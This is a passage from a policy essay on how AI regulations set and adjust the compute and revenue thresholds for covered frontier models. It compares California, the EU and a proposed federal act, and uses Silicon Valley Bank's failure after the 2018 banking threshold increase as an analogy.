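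California has twice considered a faster method. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. The governor vetoed the bill. An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation to keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) put it. According to the later analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this power with the annual recommendations. Removing it was defensible because the official who sues developers would also have decided which developers to cover, but the legislature could have given the power to another agency.

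### Officials who can change the number themselves

The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, and the AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. As far as is known, the Commission had not used this power by December 2026. It has less need to lower the threshold than an American regulator would, because it can already designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

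The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, provides that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but it contains no power to lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also points this out. The Under Secretary could probably repeal an earlier increase, since agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but could not go below the figures in the Act.

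This limit conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in efficiency. If those advances made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, following the instructions would require a lower threshold than the Under Secretary has the power to set, and only Congress could make the change.

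The limit is defensible because raising a threshold frees companies from duties, while lowering one imposes duties on companies that Congress chose to leave out, and a legislature may want to make that decision itself. The bill also protects companies from sudden changes, since a new threshold cannot take effect until 180 days after the final regulation and applies only to duties that arise later. But the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and decide only "whether an increase is warranted". The bill includes no comparable review of whether the thresholds have become too high.

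| Law or proposal | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The legislature, after an annual recommendation | Either | A new statute |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | Parliament or Council can object |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Public comment and a 180-day delay |
| Maldonado's proposal | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Either | Consultation with the private sector |

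A federal increase could also lead California to raise its threshold. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, the department would have a reason to recommend the same threshold.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force, so a state could set a lower threshold even if the federal official could not. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had released only a summary of the revision by late November. It was therefore unclear whether she had also changed the power to adjust the federal thresholds.

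Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal centre that already tests some models before release, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. CAISI has the technical staff that a legislature lacks. A capability definition would cover a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute, but it would also bring back the practical problems of capability tests.

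She also wants the definition to cover the models that pose the greatest risks while keeping the category relatively small, and these aims may conflict. If 300 cheap models could help someone attack a power grid, CAISI would have to choose between covering them all and keeping the category small. Congress would do better to make that choice in the statute than to leave it to a testing agency that has to consult the companies affected.

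### The $250 billion line and Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law shows what can happen when a legislature raises a threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, and rules on holding enough cash or easily sold assets.

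Many bankers and legislators thought $50 billion was too low because it covered regional lenders whose failure seemed unlikely to threaten the financial system. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), made this case to a Senate committee in 2015. His bank was close to the threshold, and he argued that its business carried little risk.

In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets. Adjusting the 2010 threshold for inflation would have raised it to only about $58 billion, so Congress was mainly changing its view of which banks needed strict supervision. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion if the Fed saw a need. In 2019, the Fed put most of those banks in a lighter tier, with stress tests every two years and, for many of them, no standard requirement to hold liquid assets.

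SVB grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Its assets were below the new threshold but more than four times the old one.

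Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Finally, it concluded that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

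Barr's team estimated that, under the earlier liquidity rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to raise more cash or explain the shortfall to its supervisors. The lighter tier also allowed a long transition. SVB entered it in 2021 but would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The team still accepted that stricter rules might not have saved the bank.

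Defenders of the changes, including Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules as Barr's predecessor, replied that poor management and slow supervision mattered more than the threshold. They have good evidence. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and it had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022. Supervisors could have acted on either problem without a lower threshold. An extra stress test might not have helped much, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall, while SVB's losses came from rising rates. A bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in one day also needs far more cash than the old liquidity rules required.

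The higher threshold may still have contributed to the weak supervision. Staff told Barr's team that after the changes they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. If so, the relaxed rules were partly responsible for the slow response that Quarles's side blames for the failure. This claim deserves some caution because it rests on interviews held after the failure, and Barr himself favoured stricter rules. The higher threshold probably made SVB's failure somewhat more likely, but it is hard to argue that the old one would have prevented it.

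Congress had left the Federal Reserve free to apply stricter standards to a bank of SVB's size, but the Fed chose lighter ones. An AI regulator with similar freedom may also decline to apply stricter standards, especially if a new administration wants less regulation. SVB also grew so fast that the rules applied to it lagged behind its size. The same can happen with an AI developer if its duties depend on last year's revenue or start only after a long transition.

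### Predictability and discretion

A developer planning a large training run needs to know its legal duties before it buys the computing power. A fixed numerical threshold in a statute lets the developer work these out, and leaves officials little room to favour one company or punish another. But the number becomes less suitable each year until the legislature finds time to change it.

Officials can act sooner, but the companies they regulate may pressure them. There are so few frontier developers that a small change in a threshold could benefit one company in particular. Letting officials designate companies by judgment gives them even more freedom, but the MetLife case shows how much evidence a court may demand.

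A formula would let a threshold change without a new decision each time. The JOBS Act of 2012 reduced disclosure duties for newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion and required the SEC to adjust that limit for inflation every five years. The limit has been $1.235 billion since 2022. A law could index California's $500 million threshold the same way.

A formula for compute is harder to write. Suppose a law set the threshold at a tenth of the previous year's largest training run. If that run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the new threshold would be 5 × 10^26. Regulators would need reliable figures from every leading developer, including foreign ones, and one company's enormous run could raise the threshold enough to exempt its rivals. The formula would also not cover models with dangerous abilities that were trained with little compute.

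A more promising compromise is to let an official change the threshold in either direction but limit the size of each change. For example, a law could let the official multiply or divide the threshold by up to three each year, with six months' notice and published reasons. Starting from 10^26, the threshold could fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year or rise to 3 × 10^26. This would keep up with threefold efficiency gains each year, but not sixfold gains. Each change could also expire after two years unless the legislature confirmed it, so officials could respond quickly without having the final say.

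Lowering a threshold can bring models that developers have already trained under the law. If California had lowered its threshold to the European figure in mid-2025, Epoch AI's counts suggest that up to ten more developers could have become frontier developers because of existing models, including ones they no longer offered. A legislature could avoid this by covering only models that are still in use or that begin training after the change.

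Raising a threshold can also leave a gap. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and the threshold later rose to 10^27. If someone then stole the model's weights, the developer might no longer have to report the theft, even though the model had not changed. The law could keep incident reporting and security duties in force for models it already covers and use the higher threshold only to decide which new models need a full set of published documents.
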